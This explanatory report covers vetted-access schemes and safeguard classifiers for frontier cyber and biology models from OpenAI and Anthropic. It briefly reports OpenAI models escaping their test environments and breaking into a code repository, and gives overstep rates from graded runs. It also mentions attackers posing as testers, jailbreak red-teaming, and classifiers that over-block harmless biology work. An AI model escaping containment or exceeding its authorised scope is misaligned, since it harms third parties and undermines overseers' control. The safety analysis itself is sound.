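OpenAI relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, a newer general-purpose model, in stages. Ordinary users and most Daybreak Blue users got the standard blocks, while organisations approved for Daybreak Red could have them reduced. OpenAI says it is working to extend this to Blue users, and in the meantime directs them to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By the end of November, it had also reserved reduced blocks on the newer GPT-6.2 models for organisations with Red approval.

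GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and gave it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. The Indian Express reported that all approved Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. At the end of November, OpenAI still required separate approval for it.

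OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. It says they also used the model to help develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Mozilla's ratings partly support the Firefox count, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. If the claims are even roughly right, OpenAI had good reason not to offer the model to every paying customer.

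### What an identity check proves

An identity check establishes who an applicant is, or at least whose documents they hold, but not what they intend to do. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and named GTG-1002, the attackers posed as legitimate security testers. Requiring a business registration makes this lie harder to sustain, but an intelligence service can register a company and wait a year. Certificates and published discoveries prove skill, but criminals can be skilled too. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it relies largely on the applicant's word for this.

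Anthropic also doesn't verify everyone who gets access. It verifies the organisation and the person who applies, and an administrator can then add colleagues up to the tier's limit, which is 75 users in the Red Team tier. The main protection against an untrustworthy colleague is the employer's background checks, which Anthropic doesn't carry out.

Both companies have also put serious work into preventing the theft of approved accounts. Anthropic lets Defense users keep an API key, the long password that a program uses to reach the model, for seven days at most, and will stop accepting these keys in the programme from 15 December 2026. By default, OpenAI accepts programs' requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. These measures make theft by outsiders much harder, but they don't stop employees from misusing their own logins. Such misuse would show up only in the logs.

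Even an honest user with a secure account can cause harm if the model goes beyond the systems it was told to test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. When the models ran without deployment safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia. That is a large improvement if OpenAI's tests resemble real work.

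Identity checks make testers accountable, much like Mill's proposed register of poison buyers. They discourage misuse by a tester who has given his real name and has a career to lose, but they are much less of a deterrent to a foreign spy whom no court can reach.

How strict verification should be depends on what a tier unlocks. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply and ten are attackers. Reviewers reject nine of the attackers and mistakenly reject 10% of the honest applicants. One attacker gets in, and 999 honest defenders are denied access, or 111 for each attacker stopped. That tradeoff may be justified for a model that can write exploits against a power grid, but it would be absurd for help with reading a suspicious email attachment. This difference is the best argument for having several tiers with different checks.

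### Weaker versions for people who work alone

Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tiers at either company. Anthropic offers them Defense Access and OpenAI offers them Daybreak Blue, although OpenAI has admitted a few individuals to Red as exceptions. The restriction matters more at OpenAI, where individuals can use the newest models only with the standard blocks in place. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier and varies the safeguards by tier.

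The Vanguard USA reports that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. How strong this complaint is, like the R Street Institute's objection to Glasswing, depends on how capable those open models are compared with the blocked ones.

OpenAI says it wants to widen access. It wrote in June that advanced defensive capabilities shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands, and it now backs a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The subsidy doesn't help freelancers whom the rules exclude. Under Anthropic's rules, individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, whatever they have discovered, yet a tiny company with a recent vulnerability credit in its own name appears to meet the evidence requirement. Relying so much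 on legal form is a crude way to measure trustworthiness, even though the company would still have to satisfy the security controls and Anthropic might refuse it anyway.

### Personal data and confidential work

To join, an individual submits an identity document and perhaps a photo of their face. A member's conversations with the model may describe unpatched software flaws, and Anthropic ordinarily keeps those conversations. A researcher could reasonably object to both practices, since leaked identity records would harm the researcher and leaked conversations would harm everyone who runs the affected software.

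Anthropic replies that it needs the records to detect misuse, and it limits how it uses them. OpenAI has told customers that they can continue to opt out of having their Daybreak use train its models, though they have to do so themselves. Anthropic's plan to let customers control the storage is probably better, but it is only for eligible organisations. Freelancers don't have that option, so they give up the most privacy while having the fewest privileges in the programme.

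### Two companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Security companies had long competed on staff, data and infrastructure, and they now also compete on which models Anthropic and OpenAI let them use. Axios adds that selective access lets the two suppliers restrict dangerous capabilities while making money from them.

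Both companies also restrict what members may sell. Approval for Anthropic's programme covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to work for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients may see only finished results that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from extending their access to customers, but its partner programme lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and IBM build the models into their products.

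These restrictions have a good security rationale, because a product that passed customers' prompts straight to the model would give unvetted people access to it. But Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools. Anthropic offers a code scanner that can run on Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI sells Daybreak as a suite that finds flaws and prepares patches. Each company can therefore delay a competitor's product on safety grounds while its own is already on sale. Nothing suggests that either has done so deliberately, though an excluded company would have great difficulty finding out.

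Both companies publish a good deal about how to apply for access. Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders as widely as it responsibly can, and OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, but neither assurance addresses the conflict of interest.

### Aspen Digital's questions for a fair scheme

Four employees of Comcast, an American cable and internet company, proposed public rules for such decisions in a paper for Aspen Digital. They based the rules on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the owner time to fix it. That practice made both sides more predictable. Before it became standard, owners often treated researchers as criminals, and researchers sometimes published flaws without warning.

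They argue that private selection leaves gaps in protection, because no AI company knows all the technology that communications, energy and finance depend on. It also distorts competition, since a rejected firm can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or personal connections. Releasing capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them adds to the danger. They think a fair scheme has to answer five questions.

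1. Who is eligible? The paper asks for published criteria based on the harm that an organisation's failure would cause, or on its ability to find important flaws. Anthropic comes fairly close with its lists of accepted evidence. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity in general, which is hard for an outsider to judge.
2. What do participants owe in return? They should handle the model securely, test in a structured way, and share what they learn. The companies are strict about the first. OpenAI says it wants members to share their discoveries, but doesn't list this among its conditions for admission.
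3. In what order does access widen? The paper favours phases, so that repairs can begin before a capability spreads. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in phases, but its announced schedule of a few weeks didn't depend on how many flaws people had repaired.
4. Who coordinates? The paper suggests existing American bodies, such as the standards agency NIST and the councils that represent each infrastructure sector. At present each company runs its own programme, and the US government takes part in Anthropic's reviews for the top tier.
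5. Who sets the rules and enforces them? Participants should know in advance what counts as misuse and what will follow. Both companies list forbidden activities, but Anthropic's power to withdraw access at its sole discretion leaves the penalty open.

Comcast runs the kind of infrastructure that these criteria would favour, so its employees aren't neutral. But their questions are sensible, and the companies could answer most of them with little effort.

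The list lacks a question about appeals. Anthropic said in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and it now lets them reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has also admitted that it removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, and it told them to reapply without guaranteeing that they would be readmitted. Security researchers who lose access have to ask the same company again, whereas a European who is refused a licence for explosives precursors can appeal.

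## GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for approved organisations

Anthropic can lift cybersecurity blocks for a security firm that passes its checks, but the biology blocks stay. OpenAI has a separate scheme for biologists, centred on GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-sciences research that only approved organisations may use. OpenAI launched the first model on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

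### From American companies to eligible organisations worldwide

The first version went to qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among them and describes a model that searches the literature, interprets genetic data and plans experiments. Scientists without approval could install a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

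GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed on 3 June. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5, its main model at the time, on additional life-sciences data. OpenAI also opened the programme, still a research preview, to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The preview ended on 11 September.

The extra biology training raised scores only slightly on some tests. Version 5.5 scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry, against 25.1% for plain GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, had no extra biology training, yet Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it scored 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, against 28.9% for version 5.5, and 37.7% against 16.7% in genomics. Version 5.5's scores differ between the two comparisons, so the test settings probably did too.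 These are OpenAI's own results, and the genomics test used a set-up that customers don't get. Still, general progress in language models seems to have helped biologists much more than specialised training did.

### What an organisation has to show

OpenAI approves organisations, which then choose their users. An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have procedures to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company verifies the business behind every non-government application. Government bodies apply through a separate route, which is limited to approved work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence.

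The procedure resembles the one for cybersecurity. A verified member of the organisation applies and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, an owner or administrator accepts the terms and turns the model on for particular colleagues. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that one laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone with an email address at the same university. Customers may use the model only for internal work, not in products for outsiders. Infobae reports that for Rosalind-6, a qualified person must also review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or important decisions.

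OpenAI approves organisations at two levels. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and is the only level that includes Rosalind-6. Discovery users get version 5.5, which has its own safeguards, and face stricter monitoring than Research users.

Laboratories at American universities can apply for free places through an academic plan. The head of the laboratory applies and controls who gets access. The plan doesn't include API access, so a laboratory can't connect its own software to the model. OpenAI runs a separate programme for vetted organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology.

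### One set of weights, two sets of refusals

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time. Infobae, which took its figures from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), reports that OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

A multiple-choice test measures the effect. OpenAI wrote it with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and its questions cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. They focus on knowledge that people usually get only by doing the work or knowing someone who has.

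| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | General customers | Approved organisations |
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Correct answers among questions answered (estimate) | about 89% | about 86% |

The last row is the correct answers divided by the share of questions answered. It is a rough measure, partly because the two models may have refused different kinds of question. But when Astra does answer, it seems to be about as good as Rosalind-6, as one would expect from identical weights.

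The weights are the same, so the difference in refusals must come from something else, such as the instructions sent with each request or the filters around the model. Changes like these had far less effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on cybersecurity, because its refusals came from training.

Training may also explain why Rosalind-6 refuses more than version 5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the questions. OpenAI had trained 5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology, and it couldn't do the same for Rosalind-6 while keeping Astra's weights. Approved biologists got a much more capable model in October, but it refused about five times as often as 5.5 on this test.

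SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides independent evidence of how much the safeguards on one model can vary. SecureBio tested a later Astra with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. The variants with full safeguards refused every request for help in evading biosecurity screening, but an early variant without classifiers rarely refused, so the classifiers were initially responsible for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported the early variant's behaviour, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request.

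If everyone uses the same model, OpenAI can change a customer's permissions without building another one, and the scientists it turns down can still use Astra. But anyone who gets round Astra's refusals then has access to practically the same dangerous knowledge as the approved biologists, so however carefully OpenAI vets those biologists, the vetting protects third parties only as well as Astra's safeguards do.

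Rosalind-6 is also not early access in the ordinary sense. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 18 days after Rosalind-6, and became OpenAI's flagship, so approved biologists have wider permission than the public but on an older model.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI calculates another score from the Gryphon test, in which every refusal counts as a correct answer. Rosalind-6 then scores 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indicator of high capability. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 78.3%, just below that level.

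The method counts refusals as correct answers because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. If refusals counted as mistakes, a developer could make a model look harmless by training it to refuse, even though a user who got round the refusals could still obtain the knowledge. The method assumes that the model could have answered every question it refused.

The result is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate, since a model that refused everything would score 100% whatever it knew. The two models with identical weights illustrate this. Adding Astra's refusals to its correct answers gives roughly 90%, which is more than Rosalind-6 scores, although neither model can know more than the other. (The sum is only approximate, because OpenAI took the most frequent of 32 attempts as each model's answer.)

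A ceiling is still a sensible basis for choosing safeguards when underestimating a model could lead to many deaths. Testing a version with the safeguards removed, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, is better because it measures what would otherwise have to be assumed. After the adjustment, Rosalind-6 passed the indicator for high capability in three of four tests. OpenAI rated it "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical".

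### Rosalind Biodefense

On 29 May OpenAI applied the defenders-first idea to public health. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. The Rosalind Biodefense programme pays for developers of defensive tools to use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also extended access to selected American and allied government bodies with public-health or biodefence missions.

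Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is combining the model with simulations and laboratory tests to design and assess possible treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen enzymes faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are using it to screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences.

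OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites applications from universities, charities, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies. Applicants have to explain what they will build, how they will do it responsibly and how others will benefit from the results. OpenAI gives preference to projects with a clear plan for sharing. Rejected applicants don't get detailed feedback, but they may revise their proposals and reapply.

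These conditions are more generous than Project Glasswing's were at first, when Anthropic chose the members itself. A small team with a good idea for detecting outbreaks can apply from any country and pay nothing, though it is unclear how much the team could achieve before attackers catch up.

### Why a head start is worth less in biology

The serious software flaws reported through Glasswing took about two weeks on average to patch, even though maintainers were overworked. By contrast, OpenAI says a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to approval in the United States.

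The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), another Rosalind partner, runs the 100 Days Mission, a programme to speed up vaccine development in emergencies. Its work with GPT-Rosalind includes the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, which was already killing people when CEPI got the model. Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the World Health Organization had declared the outbreak an emergency on 17 May and that no licensed vaccine existed for the strain.

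Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders get a model six months before attackers get an equal one. A vaccine takes 100 days to develop, and producing it and vaccinating enough people takes another year. Even if the defenders start on the first day, they finish about nine months after the attackers get their model.

They would also have to know on the first day which pathogen to prepare for. Defenders can find a flaw in a program before anyone attacks it, but a pathogen that somebody will design next year doesn't exist yet. Health workers also have to vaccinate people one by one, and some will refuse, whereas a supplier can send the same patch to every computer.

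Some biological defences do behave more like software. A company that makes DNA can update its screening program, and the update then applies to every later order. Microsoft researchers tested whether AI design tools could disguise dangerous sequences from such programs. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe how the researchers restricted access to some of their tools and data because they judged them too risky to share openly. A few months' warning of such a weakness in screening could be very useful.

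Early-warning systems, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment also help against an unidentified disease, though they take longer to put in place. A defenders-first release in biology should therefore favour people who screen DNA orders or watch for outbreaks over people designing a drug for one disease. Rosalind Biodefense covers screening, detection and measures other than drugs, so it seems to have the right priorities.

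### Checking the tool or checking the scientist

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers biological AI tools, which are systems trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. Carter and Butchello sort these tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may download the lowest-risk tools, including their code and weights. For the other three levels, users must show that they are legitimate, and the checks become stricter as the risk rises.

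Carter and Butchello would let a developer apply the checks meant for a lower level of risk if it hosts a tool instead of handing over the weights, because it can watch what people do with a hosted tool. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

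Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that safeguards should start with the user. They say that judging the output cannot work as the main safeguard, because nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether a new protein will be harmful, and comparison with known pathogens misses new designs. Banks have a similar problem because payments rarely look criminal in themselves, so they verify their customers and watch for unusual patterns. Feldman and colleagues propose three layers of safeguards.

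1. Vouching by institutions. A scientist applies through a university, hospital or company, which confirms who they are and what they want to do. Developers decide which institutions to trust and refuse anyone on government lists of terrorists and sanctioned people.
2. Screening of outputs. Software flags designs that resemble known pathogens, and a person compares them with the user's declared project. Designs resembling influenza would be normal in a vaccine project, but suspicious from somebody who claims to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.
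3. Monitoring over time. Software looks for patterns that don't fit the declared work, and people decide whether to suspend anyone.

An institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share lists of users they have expelled, so that those users cannot move to another provider. This would make expulsion a real punishment, but if one company expelled someone by mistake, the others would shut that person out too.

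NTI's framework is better at leaving harmless tools unrestricted, while the "Know Your Scientist" scheme specifies more fully who is responsible for a user. Rosalind-6 does not fit either design well, since its weights are no more dangerous than Astra's. Under a scheme like NTI's, a regulator would have to rate each version together with its safeguards. NTI plans to define the risk levels more precisely and to build a platform that demonstrates managed access.

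### Scientists without the right institution

Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone with no affiliation to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen, just as nobody should work unsupervised with live ones. Requiring an affiliation is fair for the most dangerous tools, but would be excessive for help with reading papers. They would let independent researchers get access through an institution willing to sponsor them, and suggest that an institution's refusal is itself a sign of risk. But the sponsor has to supervise the researcher and take the blame for any misuse, and may gain nothing, so a busy university would have good reason to refuse an honest researcher it doesn't know.

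Many questions shouldn't need approval. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a third group of questions in the BioTIER test, in addition to the two that developers should restrict. These questions cover harmless biology, including some close to the boundary, and SecureBio thinks everyone should have help with them. A scientist whom OpenAI turns down can ask Astra the harmless questions, so exclusion from Rosalind is a smaller loss than exclusion from Mythos Preview was. The loss is greater for a virologist than for a plant biologist.

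Scientists in poorer countries have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI's academic plan is only for American universities, so a laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda would need a business agreement or a biodefence project that OpenAI wants to sponsor. It would also need secure systems and staff to administer them. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the programme for using ordinary models, makes customers liable for claims against OpenAI that arise from misuse of their access. Governments whose laws forbid them to accept such liability are exempt, but a small institute might reasonably decline the risk.

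The Rosalind Biodefense announcement describes no partner in either country with the Ebola outbreak. Other organisations can pass on what they learn, but the people treating patients can't ask the model their own questions.

Fair access is one of Carter and Butchello's two principles, and they want criteria that legitimate researchers in very different circumstances can meet. Their argument about hosted tools applies to Rosalind because OpenAI keeps the weights and can see what customers do. OpenAI could therefore accept other evidence from a laboratory abroad, such as a reference from a health ministry, and monitor that laboratory's account more closely.

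### The trained insider

Vetting an organisation does little to stop an employee who means harm, because he has the identity, the job and perhaps the laboratory that vetters check for. The doctor in Hyderabad who allegedly tried to make ricin, for example, could have shown a medical qualification. If written tests are a guide, an employee's training may also help him get more from the model than a novice would.

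OpenAI leaves much of this problem to its customers. Rosalind customers must give access only to people who need it and have controls against malicious insiders. The terms for using OpenAI's ordinary models in biology are more specific, and call for regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. These rules are sensible, but the reporting rule doesn't help when a laboratory fails to notice misuse.

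OpenAI's widely available models have automatic monitors that block dangerous answers as the model produces them, but OpenAI chose not to use these for version 5.5. It relied instead on the model's remaining refusals, later review and its power to cut customers off. This spares honest scientists many interruptions, but a malicious one may already have an answer by the time a reviewer first sees the conversation.

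A small group of known users is easier to monitor. Suppose one of 20,000 approved scientists is an attacker, and monitoring wrongly flags 2% of the others in a year. Reviewers would have about 400 false alarms to examine, which a small team could do carefully. The same error rate among 100 million ordinary users would produce about two million false alarms.

Monitoring works worst against someone whose official work resembles what he secretly wants to do. In the influenza example, the reviewer sees designs that look like a virus, reads that the user is developing a vaccine, and lets the work continue. An attacker in the vaccine group would get the same decision. His colleagues are more likely than OpenAI to realise that the project doesn't need a particular change to the virus. Their institution has a reason to listen to them, because it could lose access for everyone.

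## Claude Fable 5, released to the public with dangerous domains blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. The model was about as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine weeks earlier with no plans for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 came with safeguards that Anthropic had developed in the meantime, but a microbiologist who asked it about her work still usually got her answer from an older model.

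Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the members of Project Glasswing with the cybersecurity blocks lifted. Anthropic also promised a small number of biologists a version that lifted the biology and chemistry blocks but kept the cybersecurity ones. A US government order soon interrupted access to both models, but Anthropic later restored it.

### How the classifiers and the handover work

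At launch, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also had classifiers for attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers and for work on building frontier AI.

When a classifier fires, the result depends on the product. In Claude's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place and the app notifies the user. By default, a company that has built Fable into its own software gets only a refusal and the category that triggered it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two alternatives: the company can then send the question to another model itself, or have Anthropic do so automatically. The same question about a virus may therefore get a decent answer in one app and an error message in another.

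Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block too much, and said they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes programmers and accountants who never ask about biology. The share must have been far higher for biologists, because Anthropic handed over most requests related to biology and chemistry.

The handover protects third parties only to the extent that Opus is weaker or has blocks of its own. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical laboratory questions on which experts score 22%, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 4.8 scored 47%. Because this difference is small, much of the protection for virology knowledge has to come from the narrower classifiers against bioweapons questions that Opus 4.8 already had. The gap was much wider in developing software exploits. Newer Opus models have since come closer to Mythos on some tasks. Anthropic's *Claude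 Mythos 5.2* reports protein-design test scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A more capable Opus makes the handover less annoying for honest users, but also less of an obstacle to an attacker.

With Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers on, the model made no progress on a set of attack tasks, though nobody was trying to bypass the safeguards. Outside testers who did try spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

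### The danger without safeguards

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached this threshold, as it did with several earlier models. A model reaches the higher one if it can replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached this threshold, but called the decision much less clear than for previous models. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

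The best evidence for that worry came from a harmless exercise about rice. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three outperformed every pair with a specialist, and graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic infers that the model removed the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it. Six pairs are also too few to rule out that specialists still do better on average.

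Other tests were more reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced language model user, planned a biological catastrophe, and every plan had critical gaps. Testers found the model too optimistic, and it sometimes went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. In chemistry, it presented made-up quantities as confidently as those it had looked up.

The chemistry testers also found that the model gave more help to people who knew more. If that is true of biology too, blocking the domain takes the most help away from people with training in it, including both those trying to cure diseases and those who want to spread them.

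Anthropic considers the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons low, but higher than for any previous model. It also thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights, which classifiers would not prevent.

### The cost to biologists

Fable 5 passed drug-design work to Opus, so biologists who bought it did not get the gains Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 in its launch announcement. With Mythos 5, Anthropic's own protein designers did parts of the drug-design process about ten times as fast, and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. These are the company's own results, and nobody has yet turned the candidates into medicines.

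pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes harmless requests that set off the classifiers, sessions that stopped in the middle of a task, and a running joke about the over-blocking. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of affected biology questions sometimes comically broad, but thought Fable obviously the best model anyway.

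These complaints came largely from AI researchers and general users, so they are poor evidence of how much research the block delayed. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which conceded in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges a milder problem with the company's ordinary models, whose standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

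Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for a temporary block, because biologists could still use the Opus model they were already using. The argument gets weaker the longer the block lasts, because patients are waiting for some of the drugs that the better model might help develop.

### The August revision

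On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules separating permitted from blocked content, spelled out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but resemble risky ones. In Anthropic's testing, handovers of biology requests fell by about 85%.

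In September, Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity blocks in the next version, Fable 5.1. Users may now use it to look for flaws in software, but not to develop exploits. Anthropic expected these safeguards to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

| Request | Model that usually answered in June | Model that usually answered in September |
|---|---|---|
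| Symptoms, lab results, school biology | Opus 4.8 | Fable |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Searching source code for flaws | Opus 4.8 | Fable |
| Break-in tests and exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |

The August announcement applies the 85% figure to all biology handovers, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Those could be quite different quantities, and a reduction limited to elementary requests would help research biologists little. Anthropic also intends the classifier to catch dual-use research. If a vaccine developer asks a harmless question about a virus and gets Opus, Anthropic counts the handover as correct, even though she gets a worse answer.

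The announcement doesn't include how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. A developer can reduce false positives by blocking less, so the 85% is impressive only if the classifier still catches nearly as many malicious requests as before.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

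As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 10 million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones would block 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 1 in 1,050 blocked requests would be malicious.

In general, let N be the number of requests and M the number of malicious ones. If the classifier catches a share c of the malicious requests and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the malicious share of everything it blocks is

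cM / (cM + f(N − M))

Because M is much smaller than N, this share depends mostly on f. A classifier that caught all 100 malicious requests would raise the share only to about 1 in 1,000, while cutting wrong flags by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, would raise it to about 1 in 160.

| Invented case | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Blocked requests for each malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
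| 1% wrongly flagged, 95% caught | 100,000 | 5 | 1,050 |
| 0.15% wrongly flagged, 95% caught | 15,000 | 5 | 160 |
| 0.15% wrongly flagged, 90% caught | 15,000 | 10 | 170 |
| 0.15% wrongly flagged, 95% caught, vetted users exempt | 6,000 | 5 | 64 |

Blocking 1,050 requests to catch one malicious one may be acceptable. Someone with a question about a blood test loses very little when the request is handed over to Opus, which can probably answer it. Inconveniencing a thousand such people is well worth it if it keeps one attacker from getting useful help with a pathogen. But the harm would be much greater if the thousand requests came from laboratories working on new treatments, and blocking prevents fewer attacks than the ratio suggests, because most malicious requests would never have led to one.

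In the third row, the revised, narrower classifier allows 85,000 more harmless requests than the one in the first row, but it also lets through five more malicious ones. That doubles the number of malicious requests missed and adds one for every 17,000 extra harmless requests allowed. Someone who fears a pandemic might reject that trade, while someone who thinks Opus would have told the attacker nearly as much might accept it. Without the classifier's miss rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the August change involved such a trade.

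The example treats every request separately, which is unrealistic. If an attacker needed five answers and the classifier had an independent 95% chance of catching each request, his chance of getting all five without being blocked would be about 1 in 3 million. The chances aren't independent in practice, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked question and a wording that works once will often work again.

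### Lifting blocks for vetted biologists

Better rules can let the person asking about a blood test get an answer, because her question doesn't look like an attacker's. They can't do this for the virologist, because her question may be identical to an attacker's. Checking who she is and where she works adds information that the text lacks.

Vetting is also efficient, because the harmless requests that are still blocked probably come from relatively few people who ask borderline questions all day. In the last row of the table, professional biologists send 12,000 of the 15,000 wrongly blocked requests, and 9,000 of those 12,000 come from biologists who pass a check. Exempting these biologists would unblock their 9,000 requests without changing the classifier for anyone else. If one of the 100 malicious requests came from an exempt user, the number missed would rise from five to about six.

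Anthropic now has such a scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It gives life scientists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, and leaves the other blocks in place. The first participants had joined by September, when only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. Until a biologist is accepted, little has changed for her since June, except that a newer Opus model answers her.

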